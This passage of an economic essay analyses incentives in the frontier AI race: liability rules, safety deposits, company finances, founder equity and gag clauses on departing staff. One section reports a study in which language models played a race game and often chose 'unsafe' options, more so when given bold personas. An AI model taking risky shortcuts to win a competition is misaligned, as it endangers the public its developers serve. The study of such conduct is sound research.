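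The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) takes the opposite approach and would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

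The Illinois bill would give developers a reason to publish safety information, and it might prevent the excessive caution that full liability can cause. But a developer that had been merely careless would no longer be liable for the largest harms. If the developer with assets of 50 then expected to lose only 10 in business, its threshold would rise from 29% to 67%.

The European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, but lawmakers are reconsidering the gap it was meant to fill. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation after recent incidents involving AI agents. Part of the debate concerns harm during testing, before a company has sold anything. A law that covered only commercial products would not change a developer's L when it decides whether to train a system or use it internally.

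### Paying before the harm

Lawsuits come after a disaster, when the developer may be bankrupt or, in the worst case, nobody is left to sue. Tan proposes that developers put up capital before deploying a system, either in an account held by an independent custodian or in a catastrophe bond, and get it back once the system has proved safe. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would forfeit the capital whether or not any harm followed.

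Unlike the shared loss, L, this charge falls only on the leader, so it does not cancel out of the choice between leading and following. Call it X, and suppose that the follower gets none of the prize. Leading is then better than following when

G > (I + pX) / (1 − p)

where I is again the cost of deploying. A decision-maker who counted both developers' losses would want the step taken only when

G > (I + 2pL) / (1 − p)

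The two conditions are the same when X = 2L, so the charge must equal twice one developer's loss. A developer with no rival would need a charge of only L, because it already counts its own loss and the charge has to make it count the other developer's. In the race, its own loss also stops affecting its decision, so the charge has to replace both losses.

In Tan's equation, a developer pays the charge only if catastrophe follows, but the proposal would take the capital from any developer that deployed without a certificate. A forfeit that is certain can be smaller, as little as 2pL, because the developer cannot avoid it through luck. The next table uses I = 10, p = 20% and L = 1,000.

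| Charge paid only after a catastrophe | Equivalent charge that is certain | Prize needed to lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 10 | 25 |
| 500 | 100 | 137.5 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 262.5 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 512.5 (the level best for both developers together) |

No developer could pay the full amount for global ruin. Jones uses an American figure of $10 million per life, which would put the loss from eight billion deaths at $80,000 trillion. Tan accepts that no company or state could deposit twice that amount, and regards the deposit rule as a practical target only for disasters that people survive.

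Smaller charges still help, because every increase in the charge raises the prize a developer needs before it will lead. The developer in this section's first example could pay only 50 after a catastrophe, but a charge of that size doubles the required prize from 12.5 to 25.

A deposit much smaller than 2L can also stop a particular release, since it only has to outweigh what the developer expects to gain by going first. With a prize of 100, that gain is 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, so the certain loss of 70 would be enough, even if each developer would lose a million in the catastrophe. But the deposit has to grow with the prize, and Tan concedes that a leader might willingly forfeit a large sum for lasting dominance, so the proposal also includes sharing the prize with the loser.

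Tan argues that deposits would reduce the risk of extinction as well as of smaller disasters. The same flaw could cause either, and a developer cannot know in advance which, so a penalty for skipping certification discourages developers from risking either. The argument depends on whether certification can detect the flaw. A developer whose dangerous system passed a weak test would keep its capital and proceed, and a regulator that did not know about an internal deployment could not collect anything.

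## Market position and the pressure to proceed

A company's assets limit what it can lose. Its market position mainly affects G, because G is measured against what the company would earn without the new system. So two companies that expect the same revenue from the same system can have very different gains if one already makes good profits and the other doesn't.

### Profits that a new system would replace

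*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, traces this point to the economist Kenneth Arrow. In 1962 Arrow compared what a monopolist and a firm in a competitive industry would each gain by inventing a cheaper way to make the same product. The monopolist would gain only the increase over the profit from its old method, while the competitive firm had no such profit to give up. Economists call this the replacement effect.

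Suppose an incumbent earns 60 from an existing product. A new AI system would earn 100 but make that product obsolete, so the incumbent's G is 40, while an entrant that earns nothing today has a G of 100. A catastrophe would also end the incumbent's existing profit. If it would cost each company another 100, L is 160 for the incumbent and 100 for the entrant. The incumbent's threshold is then 20% and the entrant's is 50%.

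Google faces a version of this, because a chatbot that answers a question directly can replace a page of search results that carries advertisements.

### Profits that a rival would take

Arrow's monopolist had no rival for the new technology. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery let an entrant compete for it, and found that the monopolist could then have the stronger motive to get it, because if the entrant won, the monopolist would have to share a market it had held alone.

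In the same example, suppose the old product would keep some customers if the entrant built the new system. The incumbent's profit would fall from 60 to 20, and the entrant would earn 50. The next table shows what each company gains by building the system itself.

| If this company doesn't build the system | Incumbent's gain | Entrant's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds it | 100 − 60 = 40 | 100 − 0 = 100 |
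| The other builds it and the old product still sells | 100 − 20 = 80 | 50 − 0 = 50 |
| The other builds it and the old product is worthless | 100 − 0 = 100 | 100 − 0 = 100 |

The incumbent gains more in the middle row because a single seller makes 100, while two competing sellers make only 70 in total. If a rival is sure to proceed, the shared loss from a catastrophe cancels out, as in Tan's model, and only these gains affect the decision. At an agreed risk of 20%, the incumbent in the middle row would pay up to 64 to go first and the entrant up to 40. So profits that make a company cautious when it has no rival can make it eager to proceed when it has one.

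The result needs the strong assumptions that Gilbert lists: the firm that spends most must be nearly certain to win, a patent must then keep everyone else out, and there must be no other way into the market. Frontier AI fits these assumptions badly because patents do not stop rivals from training similar models. An incumbent that goes first may therefore gain a few months' lead instead of a lasting monopoly.

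Uncertainty about who will succeed also weakens the result. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the incumbent invests less than the challenger if spending only improves a firm's chances of success and the invention would make the old product obsolete. The incumbent has less reason to hurry because it still earns profits from the old product during the search. But Gilbert notes that when the old product remains a close substitute, an incumbent may invest more than twice as much as a potential entrant. Etro, in *Innovation by Leaders*, argues that the replacement effect disappears with free entry, provided the incumbent can commit to research spending in advance.

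Arrow's argument is also less secure for new products than for cheaper production methods, because a company can sometimes sell both the old and new products to different customers. For example, a search company could keep its advertising business and also sell subscriptions to an assistant.

Theory also doesn't settle whether the company that is behind will push harder. In some patent races Gilbert describes, rivals give up because the leader can guarantee victory. In others, the follower spends heavily to catch up while the leader relies on the knowledge it has already built up.

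### When a company is close to failure

The owners of a company that can't pay its debts have an unusual reason to take risks. They receive whatever remains after the lenders are paid, which may be nothing. A risky step might leave something for them, and if it fails, the lenders bear the loss. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

Suppose a company owes 100. A step would add 80 to the value of its assets if it went well and destroy them all if it went badly.

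| Value of assets before the step | Owners' threshold | Threshold if owners and lenders decided together |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16.7% | 13.8% |
| 200 | 44.4% | 28.6% |
| 120 | 80% | 40% |
| 80 | Any risk short of certainty | 50% |

In the last row, the owners get nothing if the company stands still and 60 if the step succeeds. The lenders would recover 80 if the company stands still and at most 100 if it takes the step, so they would accept a risk of no more than 20%. Neither column includes harm to anyone outside the company.

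Lenders can foresee this and may charge more, restrict what the company does or take control before it gambles. Managers may also care more about their reputations than about the owners' last chance of a profit. And a company that has run out of money can't start a large training run, though it can still release a system it has already trained.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic earn almost all their revenue from AI. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal expectations. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, adds that OpenAI had expected at least $70 billion by the end of the year. Customers responded coolly to its new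 model, GPT-6.2. The company now expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, 80% more than it forecast in January, and another $40 billion next year.

Anthropic is growing faster than OpenAI. Its revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to figures from its share-sale prospectus cited in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) reports OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) gives OpenAI's computing commitments.

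| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Funds available | $130 billion | $146.6 billion, before its share sale |
| Spending commitments | $750 billion through 2030, for computing | $895.4 billion, mostly for computing |

The OpenAI column is less reliable, because the company is private and most of its figures come from leaks. OpenAI's quarterly revenue is an estimate based on a report in Huxiu (虎嗅网) that Anthropic's is 1.7 times as much. Anthropic's funds include a credit line, and its share sale in November raised a further $81 billion.

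Neither company is close to failure. If OpenAI can spend the whole $130 billion, it could cover about three years of expected losses. But its commitments equal 15 years of revenue at the present rate, and Anthropic's equal about 13. Both companies are relying on growth that hasn't happened yet. If that growth doesn't come, the suppliers who built data centres for them will be in much the same position as the lenders in the last example.

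OpenAI also needs investors' confidence. According to 虎嗅网, it cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $11 billion by 6 November. It hopes to go public in the first half of 2027. Releasing a strong new model before then could be worth far more to OpenAI than the revenue from the model itself, and founders and staff who hold shares would benefit too.

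### Companies with other profits, and cheaper rivals

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft could postpone their next models and still earn large profits from search, social networks and office software. This should make them more cautious than OpenAI, because a new system might replace some of those profits and a catastrophe would put all of them at risk.

Established technology companies might be eager to proceed because AI companies have begun to enter their markets. OpenAI's annualised advertising revenue has grown from $2 billion to $3 billion, according to 虎嗅网. That is only about 6% of OpenAI's total and is small for Alphabet or Meta, but both depend on advertising and have reason to fear that it could grow. Microsoft is more protected, because it also rents computing power to other companies and can profit from AI without having the best model.

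Profits from other businesses also let a company compete for longer. A developer that can pay for several failed models out of advertising doesn't need to gamble on any one of them, but it isn't forced to stop either. It can be cautious about a particular step and still be very persistent in the race. Forlini reports, for example, that Google's latest model, Neon, is taking market share.

Developers that publish their weights collect little of their models' value directly, because anyone can run the models without paying them. They may gain in other ways, such as by attracting customers to a cloud service, as Amazon may hope to do with Ergo, or by winning state support. Their private gain from a release may be small, but releasing a model they have already trained also costs little.

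A closed developer can charge a high price only while its model is clearly better than the free ones. Nolan reports from Anthropic's prospectus that price cuts and discounts reduced the company's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. If a lead over the free models lasts only about 93 days, as Raschka's figures suggest, a company that pauses for a quarter could lose most of its lead. At its recent rate, Anthropic brings in $17 billion a quarter. That is an upper limit on the sales it would lose during a quarter-long pause, because many customers would stay.

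### How commitments raise the cost of delay

So far, holding back has left a developer where it was. If waiting makes its position worse, call that loss k, and measure G and L from the developer's present position. It then proceeds when

(1 − p)G − pL > −k

which gives a threshold of

p* = (G + k) / (G + L)

For a developer with G = 40 and L = 100:

| Cost of holding back (k) | Risk threshold |
|---|---|
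| 0 | 28.6% |
| 10 | 35.7% |
| 40 | 57.1% |
| 70 | 78.6% |

A diversified company and a company that sells only AI might expect the same gain and the same loss from proceeding. If waiting would leave the diversified company 10 worse off and the AI-only company 40 worse off, only the AI-only company would accept a 50% risk of that loss.

A fixed bill is not part of k, because the developer has to pay it whether or not it proceeds. One reason it still matters is that stopping no longer saves the developer that money. Once the developer has signed a contract for computing power, the cost of training no longer deters it from proceeding, even if training has not begun.

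The other reason is that the developer needs revenue to pay the bill. If a delay means missing a payment, raising money on bad terms or losing the company, k is large. A company with other profits can use them to pay the same bill.

Anthropic's accounts show how this can happen unintentionally. The company blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on computing power bought under short contracts, which Nolan reports "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. It plans to replace the short contracts with long ones. That makes sense commercially, but short contracts let a company stop paying soon after it stops training, and the higher price is partly for that freedom to pause.

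Commitments don't force a company to train more dangerous systems. It can use the same computers to serve existing customers or run safety tests, or it can rent them out, and suppliers may agree to new terms. These options limit k as long as demand for computing power stays high.

A joint pause would lower k in one respect, because customers would have no better model to switch to. But developers would still have bills to pay, and one that needs rapid growth to pay them could oppose a pause even if every rival had promised to keep it.

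### The race experiment

The companies' accounts show pressure but not how people respond to it. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han offers some evidence on that. Players tended to copy a rival's unsafe choices and to take more risks when they were behind.

The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Each played a company in a two-player race that lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from then on. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, while each round paid between 0.6 and 2.4. The winner could lose all their earnings from the race to a setback. The risk was at its maximum for a winner who had always chosen the unsafe option, and half that for one who had chosen it half the time.

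| Maximum risk of a setback | Players analysed | Unsafe choices from round two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Players in the 10% group made unsafe choices significantly more often than those in the other two groups. The lower risk may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers added the 10% group months later, after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the others.

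The prize helps to explain why even a 90% maximum deterred so few people. If both players choose safely for nine rounds, they tie and each earns 59. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with only a 10% risk of losing everything, so expected earnings rise to about 99. Because a small lead was worth so much, a player who was slightly behind had a strong reason to catch up.

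The evidence that falling behind led players to choose unsafely is weaker than the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, suggests. In one of the two fullest analyses, when both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in the other analysis, which left out first-round choices. When a player had just chosen unsafely and the rival safely, the estimate was that being further behind lowered the odds of an unsafe choice.

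### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares how seven language models and the human players played the first five rounds of the two-person game.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

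Being behind had no consistent effect on the models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafely 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When it was told it was running a company with a large appetite for risk, it chose unsafely more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). GPT-5.4-nano, without such an instruction, chose unsafely about 85% of the time regardless of its position.

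These instructions affected choices far more than position did. Among the models tested, moving from the most cautious character to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The human players' attitudes to risk had hardly affected their choices.

Some models may also have misunderstood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. This doesn't show that the other seven models made the same mistakes, but they could have made sensible-looking moves without keeping track of the race.

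Neither study can show how a company would behave. The human players could earn a bonus of at most £5, and each decided alone within two minutes, whereas directors, engineers, lawyers or regulators may object to a company's decision. Players chose between buttons marked "safe" and "unsafe", but developers often disagree about which option is safe. The players' choices could not hurt anyone outside the race. Both players competed for the same prize and had no debts or other business, so the experiment tested the effect of being ahead, not of having more to gain.

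### Does position predict how companies behave?

The best evidence that financial position affects safety comes from outside AI. Akey and Appel found that the extra pollution after the *Bestfoods* ruling came mainly from financially weaker subsidiaries. A causal explanation is more convincing because a court imposed the change, but the ruling changed the companies' liability, not their market position.

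The AI industry has produced cases but no comparable test. Anthropic pointed to less careful rivals when it dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, but it wasn't falling behind in sales. The growth rates in its prospectus imply revenue of nearly $5 billion in the first quarter, more than three times the figure for the third quarter of 2025. Its choice is consistent with the idea that a successful company has more to lose from a rival's progress, but equally consistent with the company having changed its mind about what pausing alone could achieve.

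OpenAI is the more obvious example of a company under pressure. It released GPT-6.2 about two months after GPT-6, at a time when its revenue had stopped growing. But a short gap between releases doesn't prove that testing was short, because a company can test one model while selling another. OpenAI may also have planned the release date long before its revenue stalled.

Comparing leaders with followers is no easier, because carelessness can change a company's position as well as result from it. In the races between people, winners had chosen unsafely 16 percentage points more often than losers, partly because unsafe choices moved them forward faster. Pham and colleagues suspect that the same effect explains why GPT-5-nano, when playing a bold character, seemed more reckless in the lead. If developers get ahead by testing less, leaders will look careless even if being ahead makes companies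 more careful.

A better test would follow the same developers before and after a rival's unexpected release, and compare how long each one spent on testing with how long it had planned to spend. If only the developers most likely to lose customers cut their testing, competition would be a likely cause. If all of them cut it, a new testing method or a change in the law might explain it just as well. Researchers would need testing plans dated before the release, because a company can always claim afterwards that it had planned to finish when it did.

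## Equity held by founders and staff

Many of the people who make decisions at AI companies own part of the business, and their gains and losses can differ from the company's. A founder may hold shares worth billions, a recent recruit may hold options that are worth nothing yet, and a chief executive may hold neither.

### Shares, options and vesting

A share is a fraction of a company, so its owner gains when the price rises and loses when it falls. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, until a certain date. If the share is worth more than the exercise price on that date, the holder buys it and gains the difference; otherwise the holder lets the option lapse. An option's value can therefore rise with the share price but never fall below zero.

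Suppose a company's shares trade at 100. A risky step would take them to 150 if it went well, or to 20 if it led to a disaster that the company survived.

| Holding | Value now | After success | After disaster | Holder's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 100 | 150 | 20 | 38.5% |
| Option to buy at 10 | 90 | 140 | 10 | 38.5% |
| Option to buy at 60 | 40 | 90 | 0 | 55.6% |
| Option to buy at 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | Any risk short of certainty |

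The last row is slightly exaggerated because it includes only what an option would be worth if exercised immediately. An option with years left before it expires has some value even when the share price is below the exercise price, so its holder still has something to lose.

Staff who joined early usually have low exercise prices, so their options behave almost like shares. Options granted recently, with exercise prices close to the current share price, give the strongest reason to take risks, though this depends on the holder. Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, shows that more options can make a cautious manager seek less risk, because a manager who can't sell or insure them has more wealth to protect.

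Owning more shares doesn't by itself raise the highest risk of disaster a holder would accept, since the possible gain and loss on the shares grow together. The threshold rises if a disaster would also bring losses that don't depend on shares, such as the holder's own death or harm to people the holder cares about. Those losses stay the same as the holding grows, while the possible gain increases.

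| Number held | Threshold with shares | Threshold with options to buy at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 21.7% | 33.3% |
| 100 | 35.7% | 83.3% |

A holder with one share thinks mostly about the 1,000, but a holder with a hundred shares decides almost entirely on the basis of the money.

Companies usually grant equity in instalments over several years, a process called vesting, and people who leave early give up whatever has not vested. Staff therefore have a stake in the share price on future dates. If they could instead sell at 150 straight after a release, and half of all disasters came to light only after that, the threshold for a share would double from 38.5% to 77%. Slow vesting and limits on resale reduce the temptation to accept this higher risk. Anthropic's share sale came with resale limits, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns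 on AI Market* (2026) describes a series of later dates on which more of the restricted stock may become eligible for resale.

### What the founders of Anthropic own

Seven people left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the company's prospectus, which lists between 232 million and 244 million shares for each founder, or about 1.4% of the company. A special share gives the founders 50.1% of most shareholder votes but no right to profits, so their financial stake comes from their ordinary holdings (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

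The value of that stake has changed quickly since the listing. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they closed at $97.17 on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives the low of the following week, and 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) gives the record high and the subsequent fall. The last column values the 240.6 million shares held by Dario Amodei, the chief executive, at these prices.

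| Date | Share price | Value of Amodei's holding |
|---|---|---|
| Private funding round, spring 2026 | $58.90 | $14.2 billion |
| Offer price, November | $83.00 | $20.0 billion |
| Low in the week after listing | $73.85 | $17.8 billion |
| Close on 30 November | $106.45 | $25.6 billion |
| High on 4 December | $124.17 | $29.9 billion |
| Later the same morning | $114.44 | $27.5 billion |

These values assume that Amodei sold no shares in the offering. The October filing named all seven founders as sellers but left the number of shares blank.

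Each founder gains or loses about $240 million for every dollar the share price moves, so a release that moved the price by 5% would change each founder's fortune by more than $1 billion. Risk appeals especially to people who hold options, but this hardly applies to these founders, who would lose a great deal if the company failed. Options make up only about 1% of the holdings in Lichtenberg's table, which counts awards that vest within 60 days.

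Founders and staff who hold equity may also lose money if their company holds back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI speed up its own development, with a warning that rivals will win if Anthropic does not manage this. If investors agree, a pause would lower the share price. If a pause lowered the price in the first example from 100 to 70, the threshold for a share would rise from 38.5% to 61.5%, because pausing would no longer preserve the share's current value.

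### OpenAI's shares, and a chief executive without any

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a business whose investors could earn only a limited multiple of their money. Staff held units that entitled them to part of its profits. In October 2025 a recapitalisation converted these interests into ordinary shares with no cap on returns. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's share at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, which leaves 47% for staff and other investors. The foundation's holding, including rights to further shares, was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026).

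A cap on returns has the opposite effect to an option. If the share in the first example could pay at most 110, its owner would stand to gain only 10 and lose 80, and the threshold would fall from 38.5% to 11%. A cap far above the current price would not change the threshold for a single step. OpenAI's first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, so the old cap probably restrained them little at first, but it would have mattered more as the company approached the enormous values that superintelligence might bring.

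Staff can sell shares before their company lists on the stock market. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. An employee who sells half their shares has less money at stake in the next release, but the sale also shows colleagues how much they could gain if the price rises again.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has one of the largest individual holdings. In May 2026 he testified that it was worth nearly $30 billion, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). OpenAI was then worth $852 billion, so he owned about 3.5% of it.

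Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has long said that he owns no shares in the company, and he repeated this to *Vanity Fair* in October 2026. He added that if the mission hurt the share price, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). However, he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He also holds more than $2 billion in companies that have done business with OpenAI, according to a court document cited in Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

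A supplier can profit from OpenAI's growth without bearing much of its liability, so these outside holdings may give Altman more to gain than to lose from expansion. They also give him financial ties to colleagues. The House Oversight Committee (2026) pointed out in a letter to Altman that Brockman holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund.

Altman's case is evidence that equity does not explain everything. OpenAI has released models as eagerly as its rivals, even though Altman, its chief executive, has little direct financial reason to raise the share price. Prestige, mission, or pressure from colleagues and investors who do hold shares may be enough to explain this.

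Elon Musk's pay at the carmaker Tesla comes closest to rewarding success without penalising failure. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved an award of up to about 424 million shares in twelve instalments. The first requires a market value of $2 trillion and the last $8.5 trillion. Each also requires Tesla to meet an operating target, such as delivering a million humanoid robots or putting a million robotaxis into service. Like an option, the award pays nothing if Tesla falls short, but Musk would lose nothing on it even if Tesla's value collapsed. He also owns many ordinary Tesla shares, which would lose value in a collapse, so his overall position is less one-sided than the award.

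### The exhibits in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Outsiders rarely see how founders think about their own gains, but Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of this thinking public. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose to enrich themselves.

In 2017, the founders were discussing whether to create a company that could raise money and give staff a share in it. Brockman wrote in his private journal, later a court exhibit, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He feared that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", according to extracts from the judge's order quoted by Fortune (2026).

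Brockman said in court that $1 billion would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Local News Matters reports that he had paid nothing for his stake, which was by then worth $30 billion. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit, Brockman conceded that he had not. He argued that the nonprofit had also done well, since its own stake was worth as much as $200 billion.

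Both sides had private stakes. Brockman testified about an abandoned plan that would have given Musk a bare majority, with 11% each for Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Altman testified that Musk had first suggested taking 90%. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, an expert witness for Musk, said that the rewards for being first could make safety secondary. Under cross-examination, he agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla was trying to build human-level AI.

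Brockman's journal is good evidence that he weighed his own wealth when deciding how to organise the company. It is much weaker evidence about how wealth affects a founder's willingness to accept danger, because the founders were arguing about ownership and control, and Brockman was not deciding whether to release a system he thought might cause a catastrophe. His worry about "our ability to choose" also shows that private gain and sincere concern about the mission can be hard to separate.

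Musk lost his lawsuit over OpenAI's for-profit restructuring in May 2026. A nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The court therefore never decided whether the founders had enriched themselves improperly. *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (Law360) reports that Musk called the ruling a "calendar technicality" and planned to appeal.

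### When speaking up could cost staff their equity

Equity can also affect what other people learn about a risk. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox (*ChatGPT Can Talk, but OpenAI Employees Sure Can't*) that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused could lose vested equity, which people normally keep when they leave.

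Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, resigned that spring because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, and he refused to sign. He estimated that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times*, in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024), put its value at about $1.7 million.

OpenAI dropped the terms within days of Piper's report. It told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox later published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so.

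Terms like these can mislead everyone who relies on insiders for warnings. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a system has a serious flaw, and that departing staff would reveal a flaw 80% of the time if they were free to speak. If nobody gives a warning, the chance of a flaw falls to 3.4%. If fear of losing their equity means staff would reveal a flaw only 20% of the time, the same silence lowers the chance only to 12.4%, but outsiders who had never heard of the exit terms would still believe it was 3.4%. Rivals and regulators would therefore underestimate the danger, even if they had no financial stake.

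Kokotajlo's refusal to sign shows that a large holding does not always keep someone silent. Silence from others is hard to interpret, because few people would risk most of their family's wealth to keep the right to criticise a former employer, and those who signed could not explain their silence.

### Options and risk in other industries

Researchers have better data on chief executives in other industries. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, used the fact that many American companies fix their option grants for several years at a time, so the grant can jump at the start of a new cycle for reasons unrelated to that year's business. They found that a 10% increase in new options raised the volatility of the company's share price by 2.8% to 4.2%. Because the timing came from a schedule, this is fairly strong evidence that options cause executives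 to take more risk. Most of the extra risk came from borrowing, though, which endangers lenders and shareholders more than the public.

Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) address public safety more directly in *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, which uses product recalls to measure safety problems at companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. Companies that paid their chief executives more heavily in options had more recalls. The researchers attribute this to options drawing executives' attention toward what could go right and away from checks that prevent rare failures.

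This study is less able than Shue and Townsend's to rule out other causes. A company planning a rapid expansion might choose option-heavy pay and also have more recalls because it launches more products. Recalls also reflect only the failures that somebody caught, and careful companies may recall products sooner.

The link between options and recalls was weaker for founders and for long-serving chief executives. Founders may see a safety failure as damaging their life's work, or own so many shares that a few more options hardly matter. Both reasons would apply to Anthropic's founders. A manager hired last year, whose options have an exercise price near the current share price, looks more like the executives for whom the link was strongest.

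### Did the bankers know?

A person with a large stake might proceed because they see the danger clearly and accept it, or because they have come to believe that the danger is small. An observer could not tell which from the decision alone.

Before the financial crisis of 2008, bankers earned large bonuses by packaging home loans into securities. Many people later suspected that they had sold these securities knowing that house prices would crash. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tests this suspicion by examining how the bankers handled their own houses, because bankers who expected a crash should have been careful with theirs.

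The researchers used public records to trace the home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers who worked with these securities. They took most of the names from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. They compared the managers with 400 financial analysts who covered companies outside home building and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. Managers who expected a crash should have sold their houses, moved somewhere cheaper or at least avoided buying second homes.

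On average, the managers did not sell before the housing crash, and some groups of them were especially eager to buy second or larger homes at the height of the boom. They had invested their own money in the belief that house prices would hold, and their investments did worse than those of the comparison groups.

This is strong evidence that most of these managers did not knowingly sell a disaster to others. It doesn't prove that bonuses made them optimistic. Optimists may have chosen to work in the industry, or colleagues may have persuaded one another. The managers were also not the most senior people at their banks, who may have known more.

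*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) describes an experiment that shows more directly that a stake can change a belief. Pairs of participants read the same evidence from a case in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One participant played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before bargaining, each guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy.

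| When participants learned their role | Average gap between the two guesses | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the evidence | About $18,600 | 28% |
| After reading the evidence | About $6,900 | 6% |

All participants had the same information and a reason to be accurate, but those who already knew which side they were on interpreted the information in their own favour. The researchers chose when participants learned their roles, so personality and prior beliefs can't explain the difference. The amounts of money were small and the participants were not experts, but nothing suggests that a $27 billion stake would make people more impartial.

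### What this does to an agreed probability

The threshold formula treats p as an accepted fact, separate from the stakes, but the two are not separate if stakes shape beliefs. A developer with G = 10 and L = 100, for example, has a threshold of 9.1%, so it should refrain if the true risk is 15%. But if hope leads it to estimate the risk at 60% of its true value, or 9%, it will proceed. To an outsider, it will look like a cautious developer that is more optimistic than others.

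In the model of the unilateralist's curse, errors are no longer random if a private gain also raises an agent's estimate of an action's value. Suppose five agents are considering an action with a true value of −1, and one of them has a private gain of 1. The chance that somebody acts is 75% if the gain doesn't affect that agent's estimate, and 85% if it raises the estimate by 0.5.

Sharing evidence helps more when an agent's estimate is biased than when the agent knowingly puts its own gain first. If all five agents use the average of their estimates, one agent's bias shifts that average by only a fifth of the bias, and the chance that somebody acts falls to 59%. A biased agent may still resist by finding fault with everyone else's estimates. Outside tests can correct only an honest mistake, so the remedy depends on whether the agent is mistaken or knowingly selfish.

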